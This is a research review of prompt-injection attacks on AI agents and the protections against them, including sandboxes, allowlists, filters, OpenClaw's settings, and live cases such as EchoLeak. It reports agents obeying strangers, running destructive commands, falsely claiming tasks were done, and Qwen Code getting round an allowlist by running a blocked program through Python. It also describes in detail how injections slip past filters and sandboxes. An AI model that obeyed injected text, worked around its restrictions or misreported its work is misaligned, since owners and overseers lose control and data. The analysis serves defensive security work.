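These figures can't be used to rank the mechanisms, because each was tested with its own tasks and attacks. Read-only mode, for example, could make little difference, because the attacks in its tasks rarely worked even without it.

Automatic approval raised attack success in all six products, but the gain in task success varied widely. In Qwen Code, task success rose from 50.0% to 94.6%. In Gemini CLI, it rose by only 2.3 percentage points, while attack success rose from 3.3% to 100%. With automatic approval off, a second language model answered the confirmation requests, so the 29.2% doesn't measure how well people would do. People might approve more or fewer of the harmful requests than that model did, depending on how tired or careful they were.

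Network isolation stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also blocked downloads and other connections that the tasks required. Blocking those connections accounted for 161 of the 162 task checks lost. In one task, the agent had to install packages, and the installation also sent data to the attacker. On this task, isolation cut attack success in Claude Code from 100% to zero and task success from 96% to 76%. The agent never obtained the packages in the trial that Zhu and colleagues describe, so the 76% score may overstate how much of the work got done.

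The denylist improved task success because some attacks damaged the work itself, for example by putting secret key material into a report. This benefit appears only when there is an attack to stop. Zhu and colleagues planted attacks in all their tasks, so they didn't measure how much the protections would hinder an agent that isn't under attack.

The averages for path restriction and project trust are misleading. Path restriction cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme, but made almost no difference in Claude Code and Qwen Code, so the average of 46.9% describes none of the four products. With project trust on, Gemini CLI did not start, which prevented every attack and every task. In the other four products, attack success fell from 75.8% to 50.4% with no loss of task success.

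### How attacks get around a restriction

Half the attack checks still succeeded with allowlists on, partly because an agent can reach the same result another way. In one trial, Qwen Code refused to run a malicious program that wasn't on the list. The agent then ran the program through Python, which the list allowed. It had already finished the legitimate work, so this extra step didn't help the user.

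*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many such failures to checks that approve a name when the effect depends on what the name leads to. For instance, a user may approve a change to a project file without knowing that it is a link to a file elsewhere on the computer. Commey's alternative identifies the file, program or server a request will reach before allowing or blocking it.

Commey tested this design with 74 attacks, assuming that the attacker already had complete control of the agent. A tool allowlist let 66 succeed, and an allowlist with the kind of command sandbox that current products use let 56 succeed. The new design let two succeed and held another 14 for a person to review, so up to 16 could succeed if that person approved them all. Commey built both the defence and the test, and much of the test targets the gap between names and what they lead to, so the 56 successful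 attacks don't show how often ordinary attacks get past a sandbox.

Two protections can also undermine each other. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) found this with an agent that had to upload status reports from a sandbox that blocked its network access. To allow the uploads, a program outside the sandbox forwarded the agent's requests if they were going to an approved address. An injected instruction told the agent to send a secret to that same address.

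A pilot of 110 runs and a larger set of 300 each tested five configurations. In both, the strict sandbox prevented all the harm the researchers looked for. It also blocked every harmless upload, so the agent completed 6 of 8 harmless runs in the pilot and 12 of 24 in the larger set. Allowing approved requests restored the uploads but also let the secrets leak. Both protections worked as designed, but neither checked what the message contained.

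Singh and Srinivasa then added a check that blocked any message containing a complete line from a file of secrets. The check allowed all the harmless work, but two attacks in the larger set got past it by sending only part of a line. In a separate test of 12 runs, requiring the report to match an exact format stopped both attacks but also rejected two harmless reports with slightly different formatting. A version that ignored those differences accepted both reports and still stopped the attacks. This result comes from only four runs, and the study used one model and excluded adaptive attackers.

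Singh and Srinivasa judged success by the files and messages the agent produced, because a control's log may record a block even though the data got out by another route. Their automatic check still missed three leaks in a follow-up of 72 runs.

### Personal agents with broad access

Personal agents such as OpenClaw run on a user's own computer and often have access to email, files and online accounts. Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four such agents, mostly with the recommended default settings. The attacker was either someone who could message the agent or someone who had written a malicious skill, an add-on that gives an agent new abilities. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

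The table gives the number of successful attacks out of those that applied to each product.

| Target of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's use of tools | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Files, passwords and settings that a sandbox should protect | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
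| Limits on outgoing messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs and security audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

Sandboxing held up best. OpenClaw, which doesn't use it by default, failed all five sandboxing tests, while the three products with some sandboxing failed only 2 of 15 between them. Nanobot passed all five, but only after the researchers turned on its sandbox, which is off by default. Because this compares different products instead of one product with sandboxing on and off, other differences may explain part of the gap.

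All four products let one user read another's data and let the attacker send messages to outsiders. Pirch and colleagues found no protection against either. The first weakness matters only when several people share an agent, but the second could affect someone who uses one alone.

Most of the IronClaw attacks still worked when the researchers repeated them with two other models. They take this as evidence that the weaknesses come from the software around the model. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument, but its results also show large differences between models.

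The researchers connected OpenClaw to a working Gmail account, local files and the payment service Stripe in test mode. Their attacks had two steps. The first changed something the agent uses in later work, such as its memory, its profile of its owner or its skills. The second was a request that could trigger a harmful action, such as refunding every recent payment. Without the first step, the requests led to harm 10.0% to 36.7% of the time, depending on the model. With it, the average rate of harm across four models was 74.4% for false memories, 64.3% for altered profiles and rules, and 68.3% for malicious skills.

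The attacker started these tests with an advantage, because it could either give the agent instructions or rely on the owner to install a malicious skill. However, Wang and colleagues counted an attack as stopped whenever the agent asked for confirmation, although a hurried owner might have said yes.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant of the four models. The attack succeeded only 3.3% of the time when a skill's written description contained the harmful instruction. But when the skill hid the harmful action in a program, the attack succeeded every time, because the agent ran the program without reading it and so had no chance to refuse.

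Wang and colleagues also tried three defences on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest success rates after the first step. The table shows attack success with each one.

| Defence | No earlier change | False memory | Altered profile or rules | Malicious skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Safety facts added to memory | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Safety rules added to instructions | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
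| Checklist before each action | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

All three defences are text for the model to read, so they can't restrict a program once it is running. Wang and colleagues attribute the high success rate of malicious skills to this. That can't fully explain the rate, because only 14 of the 26 skill attacks used programs. If only those 14 had succeeded, the success rate would have been about 54%, so some of the attacks in written descriptions must also have got past the checklist.

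The researchers measured how much usefulness the agent lost under a fourth defence, which told it to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or profile. The share of malicious changes the agent accepted fell from 87.0% to 5.0% on average, but the share of legitimate changes it accepted also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. The owner could presumably approve the legitimate changes, but would then have to recognise the malicious ones.

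### Good filters or weak attacks

A protection can look effective only because the test attacks are weak. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, placed a second language model between an agent and its tools to rewrite whatever the tools return and leave out anything that looks like an injected instruction.

With GPT-4o as the agent's model, this simple filter cut the attack success rate to zero or nearly zero on several standard test sets: from 57.7% to zero on AgentDojo, from 56.1% to zero on τ-bench, and from 8.3% to 0.3% on InjecAgent. When no attack was present, the agent completed 74.1% of AgentDojo tasks with the filter and 83.0% without it. The margins of error overlap, so the true difference may be smaller.

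Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude both that the filter is good and that the tests are too easy. They also found a serious fault in a fourth test, Agent Security Bench, which forced malicious tools into the agent's working set and counted any use of them as a successful injection. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.25% with no defence. This was a larger drop than the filter produced on the original version, where attack success was still 16.3%.

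Testing defences against stronger attacks can help show whether a filter works well or the original attack was weak. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did this on one group of AgentDojo tasks. They started with an existing attack and moved to stronger ones only when it failed. The next attacks disguised the instruction as trustworthy information about the data, and the last used a language model that was given information about the defence and revised its attempts over ten rounds.

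| Filter | Existing attack | After adding disguised attacks | After adding adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, an earlier filter | 8.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% |
| The rewriting filter | 0% | 12.5% | 30.0% |

The two filters looked almost equally good against the existing attack. The rewriting filter did much better than the other against the stronger attacks, but it was still far from a complete solution. More determined attackers might do even better, as they did against most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

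The test also has to measure how many tasks the agent can still complete. One injection detector reduced attack success on τ-bench to zero, but the agent completed only 6.9% of its tasks, compared with 51.7% without the detector.

A fair comparison therefore needs two rounds of attacks. The first runs the same attack with the protection off and on to show what the protection changes. The second lets the attacker adapt to the protection, which gives a better estimate of the remaining risk. Zhu and colleagues ran only the first, so attackers who know which protection is in place may succeed more often than the reported figures suggest. Rewording an attack cannot get it past a network block, but an attacker can look for another way to send data out, such as an approved upload.

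### The cost in usefulness

How much harmless work a protection blocks in a test depends on the test's tasks. Singh and Srinivasa's sandbox blocked a quarter of the harmless runs in the pilot and half in the larger set. It worked the same way in both, but the larger set contained a higher proportion of uploads. An operator whose agent never needs the network could use the same sandbox with almost no harmless work blocked.

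It also depends on whether researchers count single steps or whole jobs. Commey's design completed 43 of 46 harmless operations, or about 93%, but only 4 of 7 complete workflows. This is roughly what one would expect if a workflow fails whenever one of its steps does. If each step succeeds 93.5% of the time, independently of the others, a job with eight steps succeeds with probability

0.935^8 ≈ 58%.

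These drawbacks also affect security, because operators can turn off a protection that gets in their way. A mild control that most operators keep on may therefore prevent more attacks than a strict one that many turn off. None of the experiments measured how many people keep a protection on, but people do have a reason to turn one off. For example, a Qwen Code user who switches on automatic approval may notice the extra finished work every day but not the greater danger until an attack succeeds.

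## The OpenClaw dispute and the settings its users choose

The clearest recent dispute over missing protections concerns OpenClaw, one of the personal agents that Pirch and colleagues tested. One group of researchers ran it without safeguards its maintainers recommend, and OpenClaw's creator objected to studies of that kind. Another group tested some of the safeguards and looked for evidence of how many users turn them on.

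### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in February. An owner set up and controlled each agent. Each had an email account, long-term memory and a shell, and could talk to people on the group-chat service Discord. Four agents used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

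Twenty AI researchers accepted an invitation to break the agents in any way they could. They found at least ten significant security breaches, and the paper describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who didn't own them, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not.

In the first case, a researcher asked somebody else's agent, Ash, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash revealed that the secret existed, so the researcher asked it to delete the email involved. Ash had no tool for deleting email because its setup was incomplete. Under further pressure, it suggested resetting the whole email account, and the researcher approved this twice. The reset cut Ash off from its mail, and Ash had not properly checked that the secret was gone.

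The missing tool was a fault in one installation, and most owners might never encounter it. Ash would also follow a stranger's orders, which is a more general weakness, but it leads to harm only if strangers can reach the agent. Much of the dispute is about whether they normally can.

### Where the setup departed from OpenClaw's defaults and advice

| | In the study | OpenClaw's default or advice |
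|---|---|---|
| Shell | Unrestricted, with administrator rights for some agents | By default, commands run without approval; the cautious starting configuration turns the shell off |
| Other tools | No restrictions | Start with the smallest access that works |
| People who can give instructions | Owners and researchers trying to break the agents | Only people who trust one another |
| Computer | A separate virtual machine for each agent | Preferably a separate machine or user account; on a personal computer, the agent can by default reach all local files and credentials |

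Shapira and colleagues describe the unrestricted shell and tools as departures from the default settings. The shell may differ less from the default than this suggests, because by May 2026 OpenClaw's documentation described running commands without approval prompts as a deliberate default for a trusted owner. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version released in March also let the model decide whether to run commands. Shapira and colleagues also list the agents' ability to edit their own operating instructions as a change, but they earlier describe it as part of OpenClaw's standard design. Giving some agents administrator rights is a clearer departure from the defaults.

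The virtual machines added protection by keeping a hijacked agent away from the files on its owner's laptop, which an agent installed there could normally reach. The hijacked agent could still damage its own machine and accounts.

Most importantly, Shapira and colleagues did not follow OpenClaw's security advice. They acknowledge this, and also that OpenClaw agents are not meant to interact with several users and that untrusted people should not have direct access to channels such as Discord. They call their setup "homebrewed" for this reason.

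### The maintainers' objections

Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, responded to such research in a conference talk in April 2026. According to the organiser's account, AI Engineer's *State of the Claw* (2026), he disputed demonstrations that ignore the project's recommendations or deliberately expand an agent's privileges. He argued that security evaluations should disclose the configuration and access needed to produce the behaviour they report.

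The organiser's account does not name the paper he had in mind, but two machine-written summaries of the talk do. In Video Highlight's *State of the Claw*, he criticises *Agents of Chaos* for failing to give practical security recommendations. In *OpenClaw's Hypergrowth*, he accuses the researchers of ignoring the security documentation, running the agents with administrator rights and leaving this out for dramatic effect. Neither summary is reliable for his exact words. The second, for example, lists OpenClaw as receiving 1,142 security reports a day in its opening line and 16.6 a day further down.

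If Steinberger did accuse the researchers of hiding their settings, the accusation is wrong about the April 2026 version of the paper, which describes the administrator rights and the departures from OpenClaw's advice. The accusation may be fairer when applied to some of the press coverage. The title of Tangermann's Futurism article on the study, *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster*, could lead readers to think the findings apply to every OpenClaw agent.

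His complaint about the threat model is stronger, because a test in which strangers give orders to an agent is weak evidence about an agent that takes orders only from its owner.

Shapira and colleagues also did not run the same attacks on another agent product, or on OpenClaw set up as its maintainers advise, so they can't say how many of the failures came from OpenClaw, the models or the extra privileges. Pirch and colleagues found that all four products they tested let one user read another's data, mostly on default settings, so at least that weakness was neither unique to OpenClaw nor a result of administrator rights.

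### The boundary OpenClaw promises to defend

OpenClaw runs through a gateway, a program that connects a model to messaging services, memory and tools. As of 26 February, OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) assumed one trusted operator per gateway and warned against sharing a gateway or agent among people who might attack one another. For such people, it called for separate gateways and passwords, ideally on separate computers.

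OpenClaw's maintainers have since expanded their guidance to support group chats and several users on one gateway, provided the users trust one another. The guidance would still not cover the tests in *Agents of Chaos*, because the researchers were trying to break the agents.

When teammates use the same gateway, everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools, according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can also read every conversation on the gateway, including those of other users. An owner can assign roles that limit what each teammate may do, but the maintainers describe these as guardrails for collaboration, not as a way to isolate users from one another.

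The maintainers usually close reports that assume hostile users on a shared gateway, as well as reports of prompt injection that doesn't get past a login, a policy or a sandbox. However, they don't trust the model. An advisory in OSV (2026), a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a high-severity flaw that let an agent change gateway settings that should have been off limits. The maintainers fixed it in April by allowing only a short list of changes. An injection can therefore count as a vulnerability if it crosses a barrier that OpenClaw is supposed to enforce.

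The two sides largely agree on the underlying weakness. The maintainers write that in most failures, "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked", which is roughly what happened to Ash. They advise owners to decide first who can talk to the agent and then what it can do, and to assume that someone can manipulate the model. Shapira and colleagues think the same behaviour needs urgent attention from lawyers and policymakers as well as engineers.

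### Whether the setup was realistic

Shapira and colleagues say they aimed to show that critical vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate failure rates, and they defend this aim with the counterexample argument. But they also claim in their abstract to have found vulnerabilities in "realistic deployment settings". This is consistent with "homebrewed" if "realistic" means that people could plausibly run agents this way. It would mislead readers who took it to mean that most people do, or that OpenClaw's maintainers recommend it.

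Some evidence suggests that the setup was plausible. Shapira and colleagues note that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks. Registrations are a poor measure of active agents, but they suggest that many owners were willing to let their agents read what strangers' agents write. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Fortune (2026) that people could accidentally give OpenClaw more authority than they realise. OpenClaw's maintainers also warn about sharing an agent across a company's chat workspace, so they evidently expected some users to do it.

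The attackers were less typical, since few owners invite twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break their agent. Steinberger said stronger models have become better at handling a single web page or email marked as untrusted. The researchers, however, had repeated, unrestricted contact, which he acknowledged can still create openings.

A better test of his objection would repeat the eleven cases with his recommendations in place. He advises that a personal agent should obey only its owner, an agent in a group chat should run in a sandbox, and a team's agent should know only what the team may know. If the software enforced it, the first rule would have stopped the researcher from giving Ash orders in the chat. An owner who lets the agent read incoming email would still expose it to strangers, though not to the same back-and-forth pressure.

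The effect of a sandbox is harder to predict. Krebs on Security (2026) calls careful isolation one of the core tenets of securing agents, and each agent in the study already ran on its own machine. This isolation protected the owners' own computers, but the researchers still did damage through the mailboxes and files the agents were supposed to use. A sandbox around each agent's tools might have prevented some of that damage, depending on what the agent could still reach.

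### Instructions that spread between agents

Zhang and colleagues tested whether malicious instructions could spread from one OpenClaw agent to another without further help from the attacker. They used an unmodified version of OpenClaw with its default settings. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the instructions in a file it reads at every startup, carried out a harmful action after a restart, and passed the instructions on in a later conversation.

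They combined three ways of delivering the instructions with three harmful actions and ran each combination 50 times on each of five models. The attack succeeded in 63% of the 2,250 trials. Instructions hidden in a malicious skill succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 55% for instructions sent directly and 51% for those on a web page. The researchers scripted parts of the test, including "pre-installed skill packages", so the 82% may not account for whether an agent or its owner would have installed the skill.

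Each trial allowed up to three attempts, and this made a large difference for most of the models.

| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |

The average attack success rate rises from 46% on the first attempt to 63% within three. It would reach 84% if the attempts were independent, so some combinations of model and attack were probably much harder than others.

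Once an agent had saved the instructions, it never removed them, and in a separate test they were still there after five restarts in all 90 trials. In chains of up to five agents, the instructions spread to an average of more than four agents when they were passed on as a web page or skill, but only three when each agent had to write them out again, because the wording became vaguer each time.

The study used default settings, but that does not make it a test of the use that OpenClaw supports. The attacker can post in a channel that the target agent reads, so Steinberger could object, as he did to other demonstrations, that an owner should not let untrusted people instruct the agent. Zhang and colleagues also passed messages between agents through a simulated channel. Real channels carry other traffic, may restrict who can contact the agent, and have human readers who might notice a suspicious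 request. The researchers accept that the attack would probably spread more slowly and less successfully in real channels.

However, the researchers also tested Hermes Agent, which a different organisation develops. Its scanner blocked the original malicious skills every time. After the researchers adapted the skills, the scanner missed them, and the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials. The comparable figure for OpenClaw was 91%. Hermes Agent's design made the attack harder, but most of the weakness was not specific to OpenClaw.

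### Advice, command restrictions and the sandbox

Zhang and colleagues then tested protections with four of the five models. Without protections, the attack succeeded 65% of the time on these models. The simplest protection was written advice to the agent, taken from templates and guides that OpenClaw users share. General advice to be careful cut the success rate to 55%. Advice to treat web pages and other people's messages as information, not as instructions, cut it to 53%. Adding advice not to change the agent's own instruction files at a stranger's request cut it to 37%.

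Each level of advice had 180 trials, so the difference between 55% and 53% could easily be chance. For malicious skills, the second level did worse than the first, at 75% compared with 65%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the malicious instructions ending up in a file the agent already trusts, but each figure comes from only 60 trials, so the difference could also be chance. The drop to 37% is much larger and more convincing, but more than half of the attacks that worked without advice would still have succeeded.

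Two of OpenClaw's built-in controls work outside the model. One restricts the shell to a short list of read-only commands or turns it off. The other, a sandbox, runs the agent's tools in a temporary container and discards any changes to the container's files when the session ends.

| Protection | Instructions saved | Harmful action carried out | Instructions passed on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
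| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Command restrictions | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With command restrictions, agents still saved the instructions and passed them on almost as often as before, because they edit files through a separate tool that the restrictions don't cover. The harmful action could then run later if the owner relaxed the restrictions. The last column doesn't show this difference, so the two protections look equally good there.

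Even the finding that no harmful actions succeeded depends on which actions the researchers chose. They describe one of the three as needing no shell, but it used a shell command in the defence tests, so the restriction blocked it. They acknowledge that an action that doesn't need the shell could still succeed.

The result for the sandbox is more reliable because it does not depend on the model's judgement. If changes to the agent's files never leave the temporary container, the instructions can't survive a restart, however persuasive they are. OpenClaw owners can still weaken this protection by allowing selected tools to run outside the sandbox.

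Zhang and colleagues call the sandbox the only built-in control that breaks the cycle, but they did not test the cautious starting configuration that OpenClaw's maintainers publish. That configuration turns off both the file tools and the shell. The attack starts by changing a file, so it would probably fail at the first stage there too. However, an agent without file tools or a shell can do much less for its owner.

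The sandbox probably has a drawback as well. OpenClaw agents keep memories and adjust their own instructions by editing files, so a container that discards malicious changes could also discard changes the owner wants. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much useful work the agents could still do. Users can limit the inconvenience with a mode that sandboxes group chats but not the owner's main conversation. That mode fits Steinberger's advice about group chats, but it would not protect the main conversation from a malicious web page or skill.

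### Settings files on GitHub

In his talk, Steinberger dismissed one alarming vulnerability partly because, he said, hardly anyone meaningfully uses the setup it affected. AI Engineer's account of the talk includes no count of users to support this claim.

On 27 April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected all 104 OpenClaw settings files they could find through GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After removing duplicates, they could read 82.

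| Type of file | Number | Command restrictions on | Sandbox on | Gateway login on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups of users' settings | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All readable files | 82 | 3 | 0 | 51 |

Most of the other files are templates, which people may or may not use. The backups and deployments are better evidence, but there are only 50 of them. When a random sample of *n* files contains no sandboxes, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true share is

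1 − 0.025^(1/*n*).

This gives 9.7% for the 36 backups, 23.2% for the 14 deployments and 7.1% for both groups together. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations, so even 7.1% would mean more than 2,800 installations with a sandbox. Their statement that no operator uses one goes further than their data.

Those limits would hold only if the files were a random sample, and people who publish their settings may differ from people who don't. Careful users might keep their files private, which would make the sandbox look rarer than it is. But programmers who use GitHub may know more about security than the average user, which would make it look more common than it is.

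The first kind of bias would have to be strong to change the conclusion. Suppose 30% of users turn on the sandbox but are only a tenth as likely as other users to publish their settings. Sandboxes would then appear in about 4% of published files, and a sample of 50 files would contain none about 12% of the time. If sandbox users were half as likely as other users to publish, the chance of finding none in 50 files would be less than 1 in 1,000.

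A more basic problem is that Zhang and colleagues may have searched for the wrong setting. They write that they looked for "tools.sandbox", but the switch in OpenClaw's documentation is "agents.defaults.sandbox.mode", a name already used in a version released around the start of February. Their count is unaffected if "tools.sandbox" was shorthand for all the sandbox settings, but if they searched for it literally, they could have counted protected installations as unprotected.

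The settings files also can't show protections outside OpenClaw. For example, each agent in *Agents of Chaos* ran on a separate virtual machine, but its settings files need not mention that. In this count, someone who runs the agent on a separate machine would look as exposed as someone who runs it on the computer that holds their tax records. A separate machine would limit the damage malicious instructions could do, though they could still persist inside it.

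Counting command restrictions avoids the naming problem and supports the same conclusion. OpenClaw's cautious starting configuration includes a command restriction, so at most 3 of the 82 files could follow it as written, and none of the backups or deployments do. Most of the backups did have a gateway login, so their owners had given security some thought. But a login controls who can connect to the gateway and doesn't block malicious instructions in a channel the agent already reads.

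Zhang and colleagues also examined 393 templates for an agent's personality and instructions. They found some security advice in 45% of them, but hardly any that protects the agent's own instruction files. The paper reports fewer than five templates with such advice in one place and zero in another. The templates also lack a sandbox setting, but this is less informative because they are plain text and that setting belongs in a different file.

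Inconvenience may explain some of the low use. The researchers found 14 public complaints about faults in OpenClaw's approval system. One user reported that approvals took 20 to 30 minutes a day and went back to an older version. In another report, choosing to always allow one harmless command also allowed the shell, which defeated the purpose of approving commands. These complaints come from people who had trouble, so they don't show how many users gave up on a protection.

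Despite the problems with the count, probably only a minority of users turn on the sandbox, which is off by default. For attacks like the one Zhang and colleagues tested, a test on default settings therefore probably reflects most users' tool protections better than a test with every recommended safeguard. This evidence does not support the more unusual choices in *Agents of Chaos*, because the count did not cover administrator rights or how many owners let strangers give their agents orders.

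### How much sandbox use would slow the spread

For an attack that spreads, each protected agent also helps the others by not passing the instructions on. Zhang and colleagues modelled an outbreak in which each infected agent meets five others per round and infects 63% of them. If a share *s* of agents have a sandbox and owners clean up a share *c* of infected agents each round, the number of infected agents is at first multiplied each round by

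(1 + 5 × 0.63 × (1 − *s*)) × (1 − *c*).

With *c* at 5%, the researchers' main assumption, the multiplier is about 3.9 if nobody uses the sandbox and 3.6 if 10% do, so the remaining uncertainty about whether adoption is zero or 10% makes little difference to the early spread. An outbreak would keep growing unless about 98% of agents had a sandbox, or about 68% if owners cleaned up half of the infected agents each round.

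These thresholds depend heavily on how often agents meet. Zhang and colleagues call five contacts per round conservative, but they don't report measuring real contacts. With one contact per round and half of the infected agents cleaned up, the outbreak would die out even if nobody used a sandbox. An agent that talks only to its owner, as OpenClaw advises, never meets another agent in a shared channel. If more owners followed that advice, it could slow the spread more than a modest rise in sandbox use would.

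## Attacks on live products

An attack on a live product must get past every protection the vendor runs, including secret ones. These attacks are therefore the most direct check on laboratory results, although most of the evidence consists of individual cases. Indirect prompt injection is useful for comparing published research with products because researchers have tested it on live systems since they first described it.

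### From Bing Chat to Copilot

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea that an attacker could control a language model through material it retrieves, without talking to it. The researchers attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open in the Edge browser. Hidden instructions on the page changed how the chatbot behaved. The researchers also attacked code-completion tools and their own applications built on GPT-4.

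They gave examples but no success rates, so their paper supports the claim that these attacks can work, but not any claim about how often they do. They also noted that some systems did not apply their input filters to retrieved material, and they predicted attacks on assistants that could read a malicious email, look up personal data and send that data out.

A very similar attack worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot a year later. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 that let a malicious email make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link as invisible characters. The attacker received the data only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July.

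In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built an attack on Copilot that worked without the victim clicking anything. They named it EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account. The attacker, who has no access to Copilot, sends an employee of the target company an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot about their work, it may retrieve the email along with internal files, follow the instructions and leak confidential data in its answer.

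Copilot had three relevant protections, and the attack got past all of them.

| Protection | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Detect instructions aimed at Copilot | The email read like a normal request to its human recipient |
| Link filter | Remove outside links from answers | It did not recognise one link format |
| List of approved sites | Stop the user's browser from loading images from elsewhere | A Microsoft Teams service on the list passed the request on |

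User confirmation didn't prevent the leak either. Copilot couldn't send an email by itself, but the data left when the browser tried to load an image in the answer.

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to do anything. Aim published the details on 11 June. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers.

EchoLeak confirms that an injection can succeed against a major product with its protections running. A test of the model alone, or even of the model and its classifier, would have been incomplete, because the attack could work without a click only if there were faults in both the link filter and the list of approved sites, which are ordinary web software.

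Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising a prompt injection to take data from a production system. The 2024 flaw could also expose a Copilot user's data, so the claim is more convincing if limited to attacks that need no click. "Weaponising" is also a strong word for a researchers' demonstration that had no known victims.

This history doesn't give a success rate. If Microsoft's classifier had caught the email, Aim would have had no flaw to report, and few people would have heard about the attempt. The test of altered traffic signs on commercial cars was more informative because the researchers reported failures as well as successes. No one can now repeat EchoLeak on Copilot as it was in January 2025, and because the flaw has been fixed, the original result is weak evidence about the current product.

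### Attacks without known victims

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores reflect that an attacker could reach Copilot over a network without an account or any action by the user. The scores measure severity rather than risk, so a critical flaw may have no known victims.

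The lack of known victims is hard to interpret because a successful injection may leave few signs. EchoLeak's email included instructions for Copilot not to mention it, so a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

A similar attack, ShadowLeak, was even harder for a customer to detect. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which can read a user's Gmail and browse the web. A malicious email could make Deep Research collect private data from the inbox and send it to the attacker's site. The data was sent from OpenAI's servers, so the request might never appear in the logs of the user's browser or employer. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. This case also has no known victims.

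The number of recorded thefts depends on how many attacks people attempt, how many succeed and how many of the successful ones somebody notices. With invented numbers, ten recorded thefts could come from 100,000 attempts on a product that stops 99.9% of them, if victims notice one theft in ten. They could also come from 40 attempts on a product that stops half, if victims notice one in two. The first product is far better protected but has 100 victims, while the second has 20. Telling these cases apart requires information about attempts and detection as well as a count of incidents.

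### A contest with 1.8 million attempts

Public contests record failed attacks as well as successful ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest run by the security company Gray Swan AI and sponsored by AISI and several AI developers. For a month in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their own rules. The agents ran on 22 models, and the organisers wrote 44 scenarios in areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support.

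Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The paper's main attack success rate is higher, at 12.7%, because it is the number of successes divided by the number of user sessions, and a session can include many attempts. Participants repeatedly got every model to break the rules in every type of behaviour tested.

| Goal of the attack | Direct attack by the user | Indirect injection |
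|---|---|---|
| Reveal confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The last row also includes attempts to make agents adopt harmful objectives, for which participants used only direct attacks. The much higher rates for indirect injection suggest that testing a chatbot with jailbreaks can greatly understate the danger to an agent built on the same model.

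The organisers then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. A single query made the models misbehave in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and with ten queries the rate approached 100% for most models. These rates are high partly because every attack in the collection had already worked at least once. They are more relevant to an attacker who can copy a known method than to one who has to invent one.

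The paper calls its scenarios realistic, but the agents' tools were simulated. The organisers describe a setup with models, tools, memory and written rules, but don't mention a separate content filter, user approval of actions, or suspension of repeat attackers. Participants averaged about 900 attempts each, which many products would not allow from one account.

In one of the contest's scenarios, a user persuades an AI medical assistant to look up and disclose another patient's records. The attack succeeds when the model sends the forbidden request to a simulated tool. A real records system could check the user's identity and block that request. The contest is therefore good evidence that models don't reliably enforce rules on their own, but it doesn't measure how often a working hospital system would leak a record.

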